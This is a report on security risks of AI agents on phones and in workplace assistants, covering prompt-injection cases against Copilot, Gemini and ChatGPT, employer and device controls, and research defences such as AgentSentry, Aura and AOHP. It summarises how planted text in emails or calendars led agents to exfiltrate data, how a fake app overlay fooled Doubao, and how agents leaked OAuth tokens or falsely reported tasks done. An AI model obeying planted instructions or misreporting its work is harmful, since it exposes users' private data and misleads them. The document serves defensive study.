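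Google changed how Gemini Enterprise handles retrieved content and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related search product, according to Ticong in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*. SC Media reported that Google had not disclosed the technical details of the fix, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it would work against variations of the attack. Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform now checks an agent's proposed actions against the user's intent and written rules before the agent carries them out, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

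### Copilot's flaws in 2026

Only one of the best-documented workplace cases lists phone apps among the affected products. In March 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-26133, a flaw that let an attacker extract information by planting commands for Copilot. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot for Android and iOS, and the Edge browser for Android, among the affected products. An attack needed some action by the user. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26133* gives a severity of 7.1 and records no exploitation.

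New versions of the apps fixed this flaw, so a phone that had missed its updates could remain exposed. An employer that manages its staff's phones can check for old versions and require the update, but only Microsoft can fix flaws in its servers.

SearchLeak, which the data security company Varonis made public on 15 June 2026, was a chain of three weaknesses in Copilot's search of company data. One click on a link to Microsoft's own website was enough to expose emails, calendar data and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Taler (2026), writing for Varonis in *SearchLeak*, points out that the emails could include one-time login codes from other services. An attacker who obtained a code while it was valid might therefore get into accounts that Copilot couldn't reach.

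Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak, but ratings of its severity differed. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Varonis called it critical, Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click, and the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 after deciding that no interaction was necessary. Varonis sells data protection, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, while Microsoft has a commercial reason to play it down. Requiring a click is a weak safeguard, since staff often learn to trust links to their employer's usual services.

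The newest case is a follow-up to EchoLeak. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026), working for Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak*. Each attack began with an email that the employee didn't have to open, and took effect when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three routes by which the data left: an image in Copilot's answer, a document Copilot created, and code Copilot ran.

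Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that Microsoft had stated in its documentation that code run by Copilot could not send data to the internet. The attack through a document could also send data after the employee's chat had ended, so closing the chat gave no protection.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The quickest fix took four to seven weeks and the slowest 12 to 16, depending on when Cato reported each flaw. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they had no patch or public warning during those weeks.

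Cato knew of no affected customers. It concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so its verdict on the industry deserves some scepticism, but Microsoft fixed all three flaws and rated one critical. The flaws also show why an old security review can mislead. Copilot had gained new abilities, including writing files and running code, and each created another way for data to leak.

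| Case | Product | Data at risk | Known attacks | Fix | Was a phone involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Mail and files the employee could open | None | May 2025, on Microsoft's servers | No |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Gemini Enterprise | Emails, calendars and documents | Researchers' demonstration | By November 2025 | No |
| CVE-2026-26133, March 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Edge | Information available to Copilot | None recorded | App updates | Yes, Android and iPhone apps |
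| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Copilot Enterprise Search | Emails, calendar data and files | Researchers' demonstration | Fixed by Microsoft | No |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Company data available to Copilot | None | September to November 2026, on Microsoft's servers | No |

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory published on 7 May, describes another such flaw, CVE-2026-26129. Microsoft also published an advisory for CVE-2026-24301, which affected Microsoft Copilot and required no action from customers.

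A phone agent connected to a work mailbox has part of this exposure because, like an agent on a laptop, it reads emails from strangers with the employee's access rights. Data can't necessarily leave by the same route, because that depends on how each product displays answers, saves files and runs code. The cases are therefore good evidence that the connection is risky, but weak evidence that any particular phone agent has the same flaw.

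### Agents that employees connect themselves

The best-documented real attack began at the maker of an AI tool and didn't require misleading an agent. In April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker first gained access at Context.ai, which made an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account, reached internal systems, and decrypted stored settings that were not classed as sensitive.

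When an employee connects a phone agent to a work account, the employer comes to depend on the security of the agent's provider, which it may never have heard of. *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a tool whose OAuth connection to Google Workspace was compromised, which may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. The incident didn't involve a phone, but many phone agents keep their tokens with the provider in the same way.

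An employee whose personal agent already books taxis will want it to see work meetings too, and can connect it in a few taps without asking the employer. The employer then has no contract with the agent's provider, doesn't know how long the provider keeps the data, and may still not know about the connection when the employee leaves. If the agent belongs to the employee's private account, its chat history may still contain copied work email after the company has closed the work account.

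When people control an agent by text message, their messaging account becomes another weak point. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a computer and can take instructions from its owner through the chat app Telegram. In one test, they assumed that the owner had given the agent full access to the computer and that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, ended up sending the attacker an OAuth token. In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token for a Gmail account and then warned that its owner should revoke it.

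These April tests should be read with caution because Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells identity management for agents, and they describe individual runs without giving success rates. The set-up gave the attacker advantages, and the tests predate newer Claude models. Still, the weakness doesn't depend entirely on the model. If an agent accepts orders from a chat account, whoever controls that account can use the agent's access from any phone. Kirk and Daly are surely right that agents "can't expose secrets they were never given", so the danger is smaller if the software around the model keeps the token where the model can't read it.

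Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 let administrators block outside apps or require approval before an employee can connect one. This is the most direct control over unapproved cloud agents, because an agent can't use the service's programming interface without an access token. Blocking apps this way doesn't stop an employee from forwarding work email to a private account, or an agent from reading a work app on the phone's screen. A total ban may push people towards those workarounds, so employers probably need to offer an approved agent that does roughly the same job.

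### What an employer can control on the phone

Android's main protection for work data is the work profile, a separate area of the phone with its own apps, accounts and storage. The employer manages that area and can delete it remotely, while the employee's photos and personal apps stay private. An employee might have two copies of a mail app, one in each area, and an ordinary app on the personal side can't open the work copy's files.

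The employer sets rules through device management software. The available rules depend on the version of Android and on whether the company owns the phone, but they can cover most of the routes an agent might use:

- Screen access: the employer can block screenshots of work apps and stop an assistant from receiving the contents of their screens.
- Accessibility services: it can limit which ones the employee may switch on, although services built into the phone stay available.
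- App functions: on recent versions, it can stop work apps from offering functions to agents.
- Debugging: it can keep the developer tools switched off, which closes the route that many open-source agents use.

As of June 2026, Google also limited Gemini's screen automation to personal accounts, excluding work, school and supervised accounts. Google has since extended the beta to more countries and phones, so an organisation that relies on this exclusion should check the current terms. Android 17 also keeps automation out of work profiles, which protects the apps there whichever account the employee uses with Gemini.

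The account rule applies to the account an employee uses for Gemini, but work data may be in an app with a separate login. By November, Google's list of permitted apps included Slack and Teams. If an employee installs Slack on the personal side of the phone and signs in to their company's workspace, the rule as Google describes it wouldn't stop Gemini from operating that app under a personal account, provided the automation works there. An employer can close this gap by accepting logins only from apps in the work profile.

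iPhones have no exact equivalent of the work profile. Instead, the employer installs managed apps and accounts, and iOS can stop documents from moving between those and the employee's personal apps. Device management can also turn Siri off, either completely or only while the phone is locked. On iPhones that the company supervises, which it usually owns, it can block Siri's link to outside AI services such as ChatGPT. Turning Siri off while the phone is locked would cost most employees very little.

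None of these settings controls an agent that works entirely in the cloud. An employee can connect an OpenAI dot to a work mailbox from a home computer, then instruct it from a phone with a fully restricted work profile. The mail travels from the employer's mail service to OpenAI without passing through the phone. An employer therefore needs rules for the account as well as the device.

### Who did it, the employee or the agent?

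If an agent uses an employee's identity, the company's basic records don't distinguish its actions from the employee's. For example, they might show that the employee opened 400 customer files at seven in the evening. The record would be the same whether the employee was stealing the files, the agent was preparing a report the employee had asked for, or the agent was following instructions in a stranger's email.

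Many services also log which connected app made a request, so investigators can at least tell that it came through an agent. These logs don't distinguish the agent from the employee when the agent uses screen automation, because it taps through the ordinary app in the employee's own session and the server receives the same requests either way. An employer could then discipline an employee for something their agent did, or an employee could blame the agent for a deliberate theft.

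The attack may also leave no trace on the employee's devices. A 2025 flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the feature collect private data from the inbox and send it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the employer's monitoring of browsers and computers could miss this completely, because OpenAI's servers sent the data. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

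A better record identifies both the employee and the agent acting for them. Since 2020, OAuth has had an extension for this, which distinguishes impersonation, where the service can't tell the agent from the employee, from delegation, where the token identifies both. With delegation, the log can show which agent opened the files and for which employee, provided the service supports the extension and logs both names.

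To explain why the agent opened the files, investigators need the employee's request, the material the agent read, the actions it took and any approval the employee gave. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises organisations to log prompts, tool calls, approvals and the data sources an agent used. Such a log is sensitive because it combines private questions and confidential documents, so it needs tight access limits and a deletion date.

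### Guidance for organisations

The Isle of Man guidance advises organisations to give an agent the fewest tools and permissions it needs, with read-only access where possible. It also advises them to restrict who can add connections, keep an inventory of those connections, and have a person approve any step that sends mail outside the organisation, deletes data, changes permissions, runs code or makes a payment. In the client-meeting task, the agent could look up free hours without asking the employee, but the employee would see the message to the attendees before it was sent.

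Approval would do little against a flaw like ReLeak, in which data left without the agent sending a message that anyone could review. Narrow permissions would have limited the loss, because Copilot could not have leaked files it had no right to open. An organisation that can do only one of these thoroughly should therefore start with permissions.

The guidance doesn't call for a separate identity for each agent, and the technology for this is still unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum notes that OAuth and other common login standards assume a single authenticated user or machine, and it lists identity management among the open problems. Kirk and Daly want organisations to govern agents as separate identities. Okta would profit from that, but the argument is sound because a company could then suspend a misbehaving agent without locking the employee out of their email.

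A separate identity for the agent can make matters worse if the company sets it up carelessly. Suppose one scheduling agent serves a whole department and has its own permission to read every calendar in it. An intern could then ask the agent about the director's appointments and learn details the intern's own account wouldn't show. To prevent this, the service should allow a request only if both the agent and the person it is acting for have permission to make it.

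Tokens should be equally narrow. A token for the client-meeting task would cover one calendar and no mail, and would expire that evening. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in such task-scoped permissions but warns that they work poorly for recurring tasks. An agent that updates the calendar from the inbox every morning needs either lasting access or an employee to approve its access each day.

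When something goes wrong, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises containing the agent, replacing its tokens and reviewing its access. Changing the employee's password may not be enough, because some services leave existing tokens valid. The company also has to cancel the refresh token, sign the agent out of any websites where it has a live session, and check its memory for planted instructions. If an employee loses a phone, wiping it deletes the work profile but not a cloud agent's token, which is stored on the provider's servers, so someone still has to revoke the connection from the work account.

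## Which permissions limit a phone agent today, and where do they fall short?

Most phone owners have no IT department to restrict an agent, so they rely on the controls that come with the phone. These controls are fairly strict about which apps an agent can operate, but much less strict about what it does inside an app, where a model often decides whether a step needs the user's approval.

### Gemini's controls on Android

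Gemini needs an Android permission called screen automation to operate an app through the screen. When the permission first appeared in a test version of Android, the default was to ask the user every time, according to 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’*. The user can change this to "always allow" or refuse the permission.

The permission covers all supported apps together. In May 2026, Google promised separate switches for individual apps "later this year". Without those switches, the user's main control over app access is the dialog Android shows when Gemini requests a session for up to six apps. Users who have chosen "always allow" presumably don't see it.

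Gemini may then ask for missing details and show a plan, which the user can confirm or correct by typing a reply. Google says Gemini does this "if needed", so some tasks start without a plan to review. Gemini works on the separate virtual display and, according to Google, can't reach the rest of the device from there.

Google promises less about what happens inside the permitted apps. Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends a message to a driver or changes a delivery address. It "may pause" and hand control back when a step involves a password, payment details, a new account or the end of a transaction. The user then types the password directly into the app, which keeps it out of the chat. Google doesn't explain how much these pauses depend on fixed rules and how much on the model, but "aims to" and "may" suggest that the checks don't always run.

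While Gemini works, the user can open a live view, take over, or stop the task. A notification that the user can't dismiss shows that the automation is running. Stopping the task doesn't undo completed steps, so a half-finished order may leave items in the cart.

The record of what an agent has done is the least developed of these controls. Google said in May that Android's Privacy Dashboard would "soon" show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. At the end of August, *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta, 2026) reported that neither this history nor Android Halo, a planned status indicator for background agents, had arrived. Google released the finished update on 10 November (Bonggolto, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2 is here*), but it is unclear whether it included the activity history. As Google describes it, the history would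 show that Gemini had opened the user's mail but not which messages it had read, and each entry would disappear after a day.

| Gemini control | What applies it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for screen automation | Android | Available |
| Limit to the apps in a session | Android | Available |
| Separate switch for each app | Android's settings | Announced in May 2026 |
| Separate virtual display | Android | Available |
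| Confirmation before messages and changed details | Gemini "aims to ask" | Available |
| Control handed back for passwords and payments | Gemini "may pause" | Available |
| Live view and stop button | The user, if watching | Available |
| 24-hour activity history | Android | Announced in May 2026 |

Google warns that, even with these safeguards, Gemini might misunderstand the request or the app, tap the wrong button, order the wrong quantity, buy something without permission, or confirm that a task is done when it isn't. These examples cover all four kinds of error that phone agents make without an attacker. Google also says the safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks" and holds the user responsible for the results, including unexpected purchases.

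In its May announcement, Google said that Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation" before it buys anything, but its help page lists an unapproved purchase among the possible mistakes. Both statements can be true, because "is designed to" describes Google's intention, and Gemini could still buy something without approval.

### Apple's controls on the iPhone

Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, with iOS 27 in September 2026. Klosowski (2026) writes in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), that the new Siri is more useful but needs deeper access to the phone. Apple has also merged Siri with the phone's search, so searching for a contact now also opens the assistant.

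Since October, iPhone owners have been able to block Siri from particular apps. Kasiya (2026), in *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*, describes the new exclusion list in iOS 27.2 and its drawbacks. Someone who excludes Mail or WhatsApp may no longer be able to use Siri to draft an email or send a text. Siri may also stop answering questions about what is on the screen in that app, and the app can drop out of search and suggestions. As Kasiya describes it, the list has no setting that would let Siri read the calendar but not change it.

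Siri mostly acts through functions that developers have declared in advance, which gives Apple a place to put a check. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, explains how it works:

1. The model chooses an action that an app offers, such as deleting a photo.
2. Before the action runs, a separate part of the system rates its risk. It combines a fixed label for that type of action with the current state of the phone.
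3. If the risk is high, the phone asks the user to confirm.
4. If the user declines, the action never runs.

Actions that delete something, send data out or change content shared with other people count as riskier. Developers who use Apple's standard action types get the risk label automatically. They can also add their own confirmations or require the user to unlock the phone first, according to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

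This design has an advantage over relying on the model to determine when to ask for confirmation. Planted text in a calendar invitation might cause the model to try to delete a photo, but it can't change the label that marks deletion as destructive. The design's weakness is that Apple's explanation doesn't specify how high a risk must be to trigger a prompt, so users can't tell in advance which actions will go through without one.

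Apple doesn't claim that these protections solve the problem. It tells developers to treat calendar content as untrusted and calls indirect prompt injection "an active research area". Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reported in June that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real use. Most of what is public about its risk check still comes from Apple. Siri's limited reach also limits the possible damage for now. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reports that Siri is not due to get wider control of Apple's own apps before spring 2027.

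### Consent on the Doubao phone

The limits on ByteDance's Doubao agent depend much more on the company's own restraint. Sacks identifies the agent's main power as INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that lets software tap and type in ways apps can't distinguish from a person's. ByteDance has this permission only through its partnership with the phone's maker.

The INJECT_EVENTS permission doesn't distinguish a tap that makes a payment from any other tap. ByteDance's promises about consent and payments are rules in its own software and policies, so the user has to trust that the agent will stop where ByteDance says it will. Tsinghua professor Chen Tianhao has called for standards that would require Doubao to detect high-risk actions and automatically return control to the user. Most accounts of Doubao's permissions predate the consumer version of September 2026, which may ask for consent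 differently.

### The client meeting under these controls

The table shows where Gemini or Siri would probably stop and ask the user when handling the client-meeting request, assuming the user has already connected their calendar to Gemini. The Siri entries are inferences from Apple's description of the risk check, and assume that the calendar, messaging and taxi apps all offer Siri the necessary actions.

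| Step | Gemini | Siri |
|---|---|---|
| Read both days in the calendar | Doesn't ask, because the user approved the connection earlier | Doesn't ask, but can't do it if the user has excluded the calendar |
| Move the meeting | Not among Google's examples of steps that need approval | May ask, because other people share the event |
| Tell the attendees | Should ask | Probably asks, because the message sends data out |
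| Open the taxi app | Asks, unless the user chose "always allow" | Probably doesn't ask |
| Cancel Wednesday's taxi | May ask, if Gemini treats this as a transaction | Depends on the action's risk rating and the developer |
| Book Thursday's taxi | Leaves the last step to the user | Probably asks, because it costs money |

With "always allow" switched on, a Gemini user might see only two questions, one about the message and one about the new taxi, which are both sensible places for the agent to stop and ask.

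The agent reads the calendar without asking the user to confirm, and a stranger's planted text would get in at that step. By the time a confirmation prompt appears, the model may already have adopted the attacker's instruction. Whether the user can spot the problem then depends on what the prompt displays. Apple distinguishes two kinds of damage. In one, the attacker makes the agent take a different action from the one the user wanted, such as opening a malicious web page instead of summarising an email. In the other, the agent takes the right action but with details the attacker has changed, such as the recipient of a message. A "Send this message?" prompt would alert an attentive user to a message they never requested. The user would notice a changed recipient only if the prompt showed the address and they checked it.

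### Access to an app for any purpose

A user who gives Gemini access to a taxi app to rebook one ride also exposes years of trips and the button for changing the home address. Google tries to limit this by designing Gemini to take only actions relevant to the task, but Android can't enforce relevance the way it enforces a list of apps, because judging relevance requires interpreting what the task and the action mean.

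Even limiting Gemini to a single app would not have stopped an attack using the flaw that Miggo reported in January 2026. The whole attack took place inside the calendar, which Gemini had permission to read and edit.

Apple's declared actions are narrower, but the action that sends a message to the client can also send one to a stranger.

Privacy law has the same problem, because many data protection rules assume that a company can say in advance why it is collecting data. Wang Yuan, a data law scholar whose work Sacks describes, argues that this assumption fails when an agent plans its own steps, because nobody can know the final purpose beforehand. Similarly, a user who approves calendar access can't know what the agent will look for, because the agent hasn't yet determined it.

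### Approvals that stay on

Matt Robb gave Muse "always allow" permissions, which still applied when a buyer wanted his address. This is the clearest example of an approval that lasted beyond the situation it was given for. Similar options are common because repeated questions are annoying. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the phone may ask before Siri sends a request to ChatGPT, and owners can turn off these confirmations in the settings. A user who turns them off because of a question about recipes also removes the check for the next document they ask about.

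Turning off one permission can also leave an agent able to act through another. In Gemini, screen automation and connected apps have separate settings. Someone who turns off screen automation after a mistaken taxi booking may believe that Gemini can no longer act for them, but it is still connected to their mailbox.

The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute studied six Chinese phones. Some switched off the agent's accessibility access after a task, but others left it on after the agent hailed a ride. This access lets an agent tap, hold and swipe as the owner would, so the agent on those phones could still operate every other app.

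The institute, which is affiliated with a Chinese media group, also interviewed phone makers, engineers and legal scholars. Privacy experts told it that users have two protections in theory: a notice asking for consent before the access starts, and a switch for monitoring and withdrawing it. The researchers found the situation "rather chaotic" on the phones they examined. Six phones are too few to show how common the problem is, Sacks names none of the models, and software updates may have changed them since. But the phones that did switch the access off show that leaving it on was not technically necessary.

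A permission that expires when the task ends would address most of these problems. The closest option on current phones is the "ask every time" setting, which relies on the user to check each request carefully.

### Do people read the prompts?

Wang supports asking users for consent repeatedly as an agent's use of data changes, but warns that too many pop-ups are disruptive and become ineffective. This is a scholar's opinion, and nobody appears to have published a study measuring how often people approve a phone agent's requests without reading them. That gap is surprising given how much these products rely on confirmation.

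In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to Android's permission screen while installing an app. That screen listed technical permissions before the user had tried the app. People may well read an agent's request to send a specific message to a specific client more carefully, because it is easier to judge.

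But users' attention would fade, because almost every prompt would be safe to approve. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 137 tasks, the rate that a flawless test of 409 tasks couldn't rule out, and that each task produces three prompts. At ten tasks a day, the user would see 411 prompts over about two weeks for each harmful action. Even if one of those prompts gave them the chance to stop it, they would have been right to approve the other 410.

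More prompts can therefore make a user less safe. The share of harmful actions that confirmations stop is roughly

share stopped = share that trigger a prompt × share of those prompts where the user notices the problem

As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of harmful actions trigger a prompt and the user notices half of those actions. Confirmations then stop 30% of harmful actions. If the developer adds prompts until they cover 90% of harmful actions, but the user tires of them and notices only a quarter, the share stopped falls to 22.5%. Real figures would require the missing user study, but the example suggests that prompts should be rare and appear at steps that are hard to undo, which is roughly what Apple's risk rating is for.

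Even a careful reader can approve the wrong thing, as SafeBreach showed with a harmless-sounding question in its attack on Gemini.

### The cost of watching

Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" when Gemini operates apps. But constant monitoring conflicts with the purpose of the feature, which keeps running in the background after the user closes the chat so that they can do something else. A user who watches all 27 steps of a task like Alibaba's café search saves some tapping but little time, and could have found the right café sooner without the agent.

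Watching the agent is also a weaker safeguard than a confirmation, which makes the agent wait. With a live view, the user has to notice a mistake and press stop before the next tap. That may be possible while Gemini is scrolling through restaurants, but it is unlikely when the next tap sends a message. Even an attentive user could not see the kind of faint text that models read in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

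Google asks users to be "extra watchful" when a task is important or a mistake could be a problem, and to avoid automation for emergencies and tasks involving sensitive information. This is workable for simple tasks, since the agent can compare taxi prices alone while the user reads their mail, provided the user watches when it is about to message a client. But following Google's advice also means that users must do most of the work on the tasks they would most like to hand over, such as sorting out a bill or a medical appointment.

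### What specialists advise people to withhold

Security specialists who have given public advice mostly agree that email is the account to protect. Joe Sullivan, a former chief security officer of Facebook, advises people trying out agents not to grant permanent access to email or other services, according to The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026). He had an agent book him a rental car without giving it access to his Avis account. He recommends that people "start narrow" and add access as they come to trust the agent, because consumers have no security team to step in. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, also warns against handing over emails, documents and passwords.

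Hed Kovetz, another security specialist, goes further in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, saying he would love the help but doesn't trust any agent now on sale with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that someone could exploit the agent and that it might exceed its instructions. EFF is also concerned about private conversations, and publishes steps for keeping Gemini and Apple Intelligence out of secure chat apps. It complains that poor documentation makes it hard to tell what the companies do with messages their assistants summarise.

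These are professional opinions, and some of the people giving them work for companies that sell security. The case for withholding email is still strong, because a mailbox combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Without email access, the agent in the client-meeting task could still move the calendar entry and prepare the taxi booking, and the user would only have to write one short message to the attendees.

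Sullivan's idea of extending access as trust grows needs more care. A few weeks of correct bookings are decent evidence that an agent can handle bookings, but very little evidence of how it would respond to a planted instruction, because it may not have encountered one in that time.

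## Do newer permission designs reduce the risk?

Newer permission designs would probably reduce the risk, mainly by blocking actions unrelated to the user's request. Researchers have built several designs that put the limits in the software around the model, so if the model is misled into attempting a harmful step, the phone won't carry it out. The evidence so far comes from demonstrations and small tests that the designers ran themselves, mostly on simulated phones or purpose-built apps. No phone on sale appears to use any of these designs in full.

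A model can recognise a danger when asked about it and still miss it while working, which is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. In *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o spotted the risk in 92% of cases when shown the risky content from a set of phone tasks, but refused or asked for consent in only 36% when operating a simulated phone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 92% to 66%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well both ways. These models are old, but newer ones also need more than warnings. In Chen and colleagues' test, over a third of attacks on Qwen3.5 still worked after a warning about untrusted content.

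### A permission that ends with the task

AgentSentry, which Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025) described in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, is the simplest of the designs. It gives the agent a task-scoped permission and blocks everything else:

1. The user gives an instruction, such as registering for an app with a code that will arrive by email.
2. Software turns the instruction into a structured description of the task and finds a matching security template.
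3. From the template, it writes a temporary set of rules. Each rule names the agent, a resource, an operation and the task it belongs to. For the registration, the agent may read mail from the app's own domain but may not send or forward any.
4. A separate component intercepts every action the agent attempts and blocks it unless a rule allows it.
5. When the task ends, the rules expire.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated Android phone in October 2025. The email with the registration code also contained a planted instruction to forward private mail. The agent forwarded the mail when it ran without AgentSentry. It tried to do the same with AgentSentry running, but the software's rules blocked the email, and the agent went on to complete the registration.

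This is one demonstration with one attack, so it provides no success rate. Registration is also an easy case, because the agent never needs to send an email. Many everyday tasks require outgoing messages, and it is harder to write a safe rule that allows them.

### The client meeting under a task-scoped permission

The client-meeting request doesn't name the event or its attendees, so the software would have to build the permission in stages. It would first let the agent read Wednesday's and Thursday's calendar entries. Once the meeting was identified, the software would lock in that event and its attendee list for the rest of the task. It should copy the list directly from the calendar, because planted text might already have misled the model.

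| What the agent tries to do | Would the permission allow it? |
|---|---|
| Read Wednesday's and Thursday's calendar entries | Yes |
| Move the client meeting to Thursday | Yes |
| Create a new event that lists the user's other meetings | No |
| Message the people on the attendee list | Yes |
| Message anyone else | No |
| Swap Wednesday's taxi for one on Thursday | Yes |
| Change the home address saved in the taxi app | No |
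| Send the attendees notes from a different meeting | Yes |
| Book the taxi to an address that a stranger planted | Yes |

Blocking new events would have stopped the calendar attack on Gemini that Miggo reported, which a limit on apps could not.

The permission would still allow the agent to send notes from a different meeting and book a taxi to the planted address, because the task includes sending a message and booking a taxi. The software could require the destination from the old booking, but then the taxi would go to the wrong place if the client really had changed the venue. To prevent this kind of harm, the system must track where information came from as well as what the agent does.

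### What Doubao did in Tsinghua's tests

In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ByteDance's Doubao phone agent before proposing their own design. When they asked Doubao to open WeChat or Gmail, it could open a fake version instead, because it identified apps by superficial signs such as the icon and name. Google's list of permitted apps includes their signing certificates, which should protect Gemini from this mistake.

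In another test, the user asked Doubao to check a recent email. Doubao tapped a link in the message without checking the address. When the page failed to open in the mail app, it copied the address into a browser and opened it there. Working around obstacles is useful when an agent is booking a taxi, but here it led Doubao towards a potentially malicious website.

Working on a separate virtual display didn't protect Doubao from a malicious test app. The app, which had accessibility access and permission to draw over other apps, detected when Doubao opened Gmail on that display. It then showed a fake notice that only the agent could see, and Doubao tapped it. Gemini also works on a virtual display, which may be better isolated, but this result is a reason not to assume so.

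Some of Doubao's protections worked. It refused to delete email or transfer money, and it couldn't take screenshots of pages that apps had marked as protected, which supports ByteDance's earlier statement on this. Zou and colleagues published these tests in February 2026, before the consumer version came out. The results come from individual runs, so they don't establish how often Doubao made each mistake.

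### How Aura divides the work

Aura, the design that Zou and colleagues propose, splits the agent's job into three parts. A system agent interprets the request and makes a plan but can't operate other companies' apps. Each app has its own confined agent, which receives only the details it needs. For the client meeting, the calendar's agent would receive the event and its new time, and the taxi app's agent would receive the booking details. A protected part of the operating system, called the kernel, passes every message between them and makes four kinds of checks:

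- Identity: every agent has a signed credential that sets the most it may ever do. A fake WeChat would not have a valid one.
- Inputs: the kernel looks for sensitive details before text goes to a cloud model, and marks outside text as data so that the model won't treat it as an instruction.
- Origin: information from a website or another app keeps a label that says so, even after the model rewords it. If the agent then tries to use it in a sensitive action such as a payment, the user has to approve.
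- Actions: the kernel intercepts steps such as payments, software installation and access to contacts. App agents can contact only the internet addresses listed in their credentials.

The checks on credentials and internet addresses follow fixed rules, so persuasive text can't change their outcome. But Aura also uses a language model to judge whether an action fits the user's request, and that model can make mistakes or be misled by planted text.

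Aura's optional faster mode weakens the protection further. Once an action of a given type has passed its check, Aura lets later actions of that type go ahead while it checks them in the background, so a warning about a message to a client would come too late to stop it.

### What Aura's results measure

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 of MobileSafetyBench's 250 tasks.

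| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| Attack success rate on high-risk tasks | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| Average time per task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

Doubao's attack success rate is "about 40%" in the paper's summary, which matches these counts, but "over 50%" in its introduction. The higher figure may exclude the ten tasks with planted instructions, since the rates on the other 35 high-risk tasks were 54% and 51%.

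Doubao resisted all ten of the tasks with planted instructions, so Aura could not do better on them. Aura's advantage came from tasks in which doing what the user asked would cause harm. In one, the user asked the agent to comment on a social media post containing hate speech. In another, the agent had to forward a memo containing a passcode, although the memo said not to include the passcode. Doubao sent the passcode, while Aura blocked the message. The 4.4% is therefore decent evidence that Aura declines harmful requests, but weak evidence that it resists instructions planted by a stranger.

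The comparison was also uneven. Doubao worked through the screens of real apps, while Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock app interfaces and used Gemini 3 Flash. Much of Aura's advantage in speed and completed tasks probably came from the mock interfaces. For instance, both versions of Doubao reported sending a text from a phone without a SIM card, even though the screen showed an error. An app interface that returns a plain failure code makes that mistake much less likely.

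Zou and colleagues did not run the same model on the same interfaces without the kernel, so their results don't show how much the security checks contributed. The sample is also small, and two failures in 45 tasks are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 13%, at 95% confidence.

### Hiding sensitive data from the agent

A permitted action can still carry private information. To address this, AOHP, a modified version of Android, replaces sensitive details with placeholders before the agent sees them (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The agent might know that the user has a home address without knowing what it is. To fill in a taxi's pickup point, the agent refers to the placeholder, and a trusted part of the system enters the real address after checking the rules and, if necessary, asking the user.

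The system also labels the data and keeps the label attached when the agent copies the data or combines it with other text. It checks labelled data again before it leaves the phone. An approval request can then show where the information came from, where it is going and why. If Meta's agent Muse had worked this way, Matt Robb might have seen that it was about to give his home address to a keyboard buyer, unless his "always allow" permissions also covered that request.

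Zhao and colleagues tested AOHP's security with five checks in a payment app built for the purpose, with its sensitive fields already labelled. AOHP passed all five. For example, the agent saw placeholders instead of card details, and payments required the user's consent. These checks show that the mechanism works as designed, but none involved an attacker trying to bypass it.

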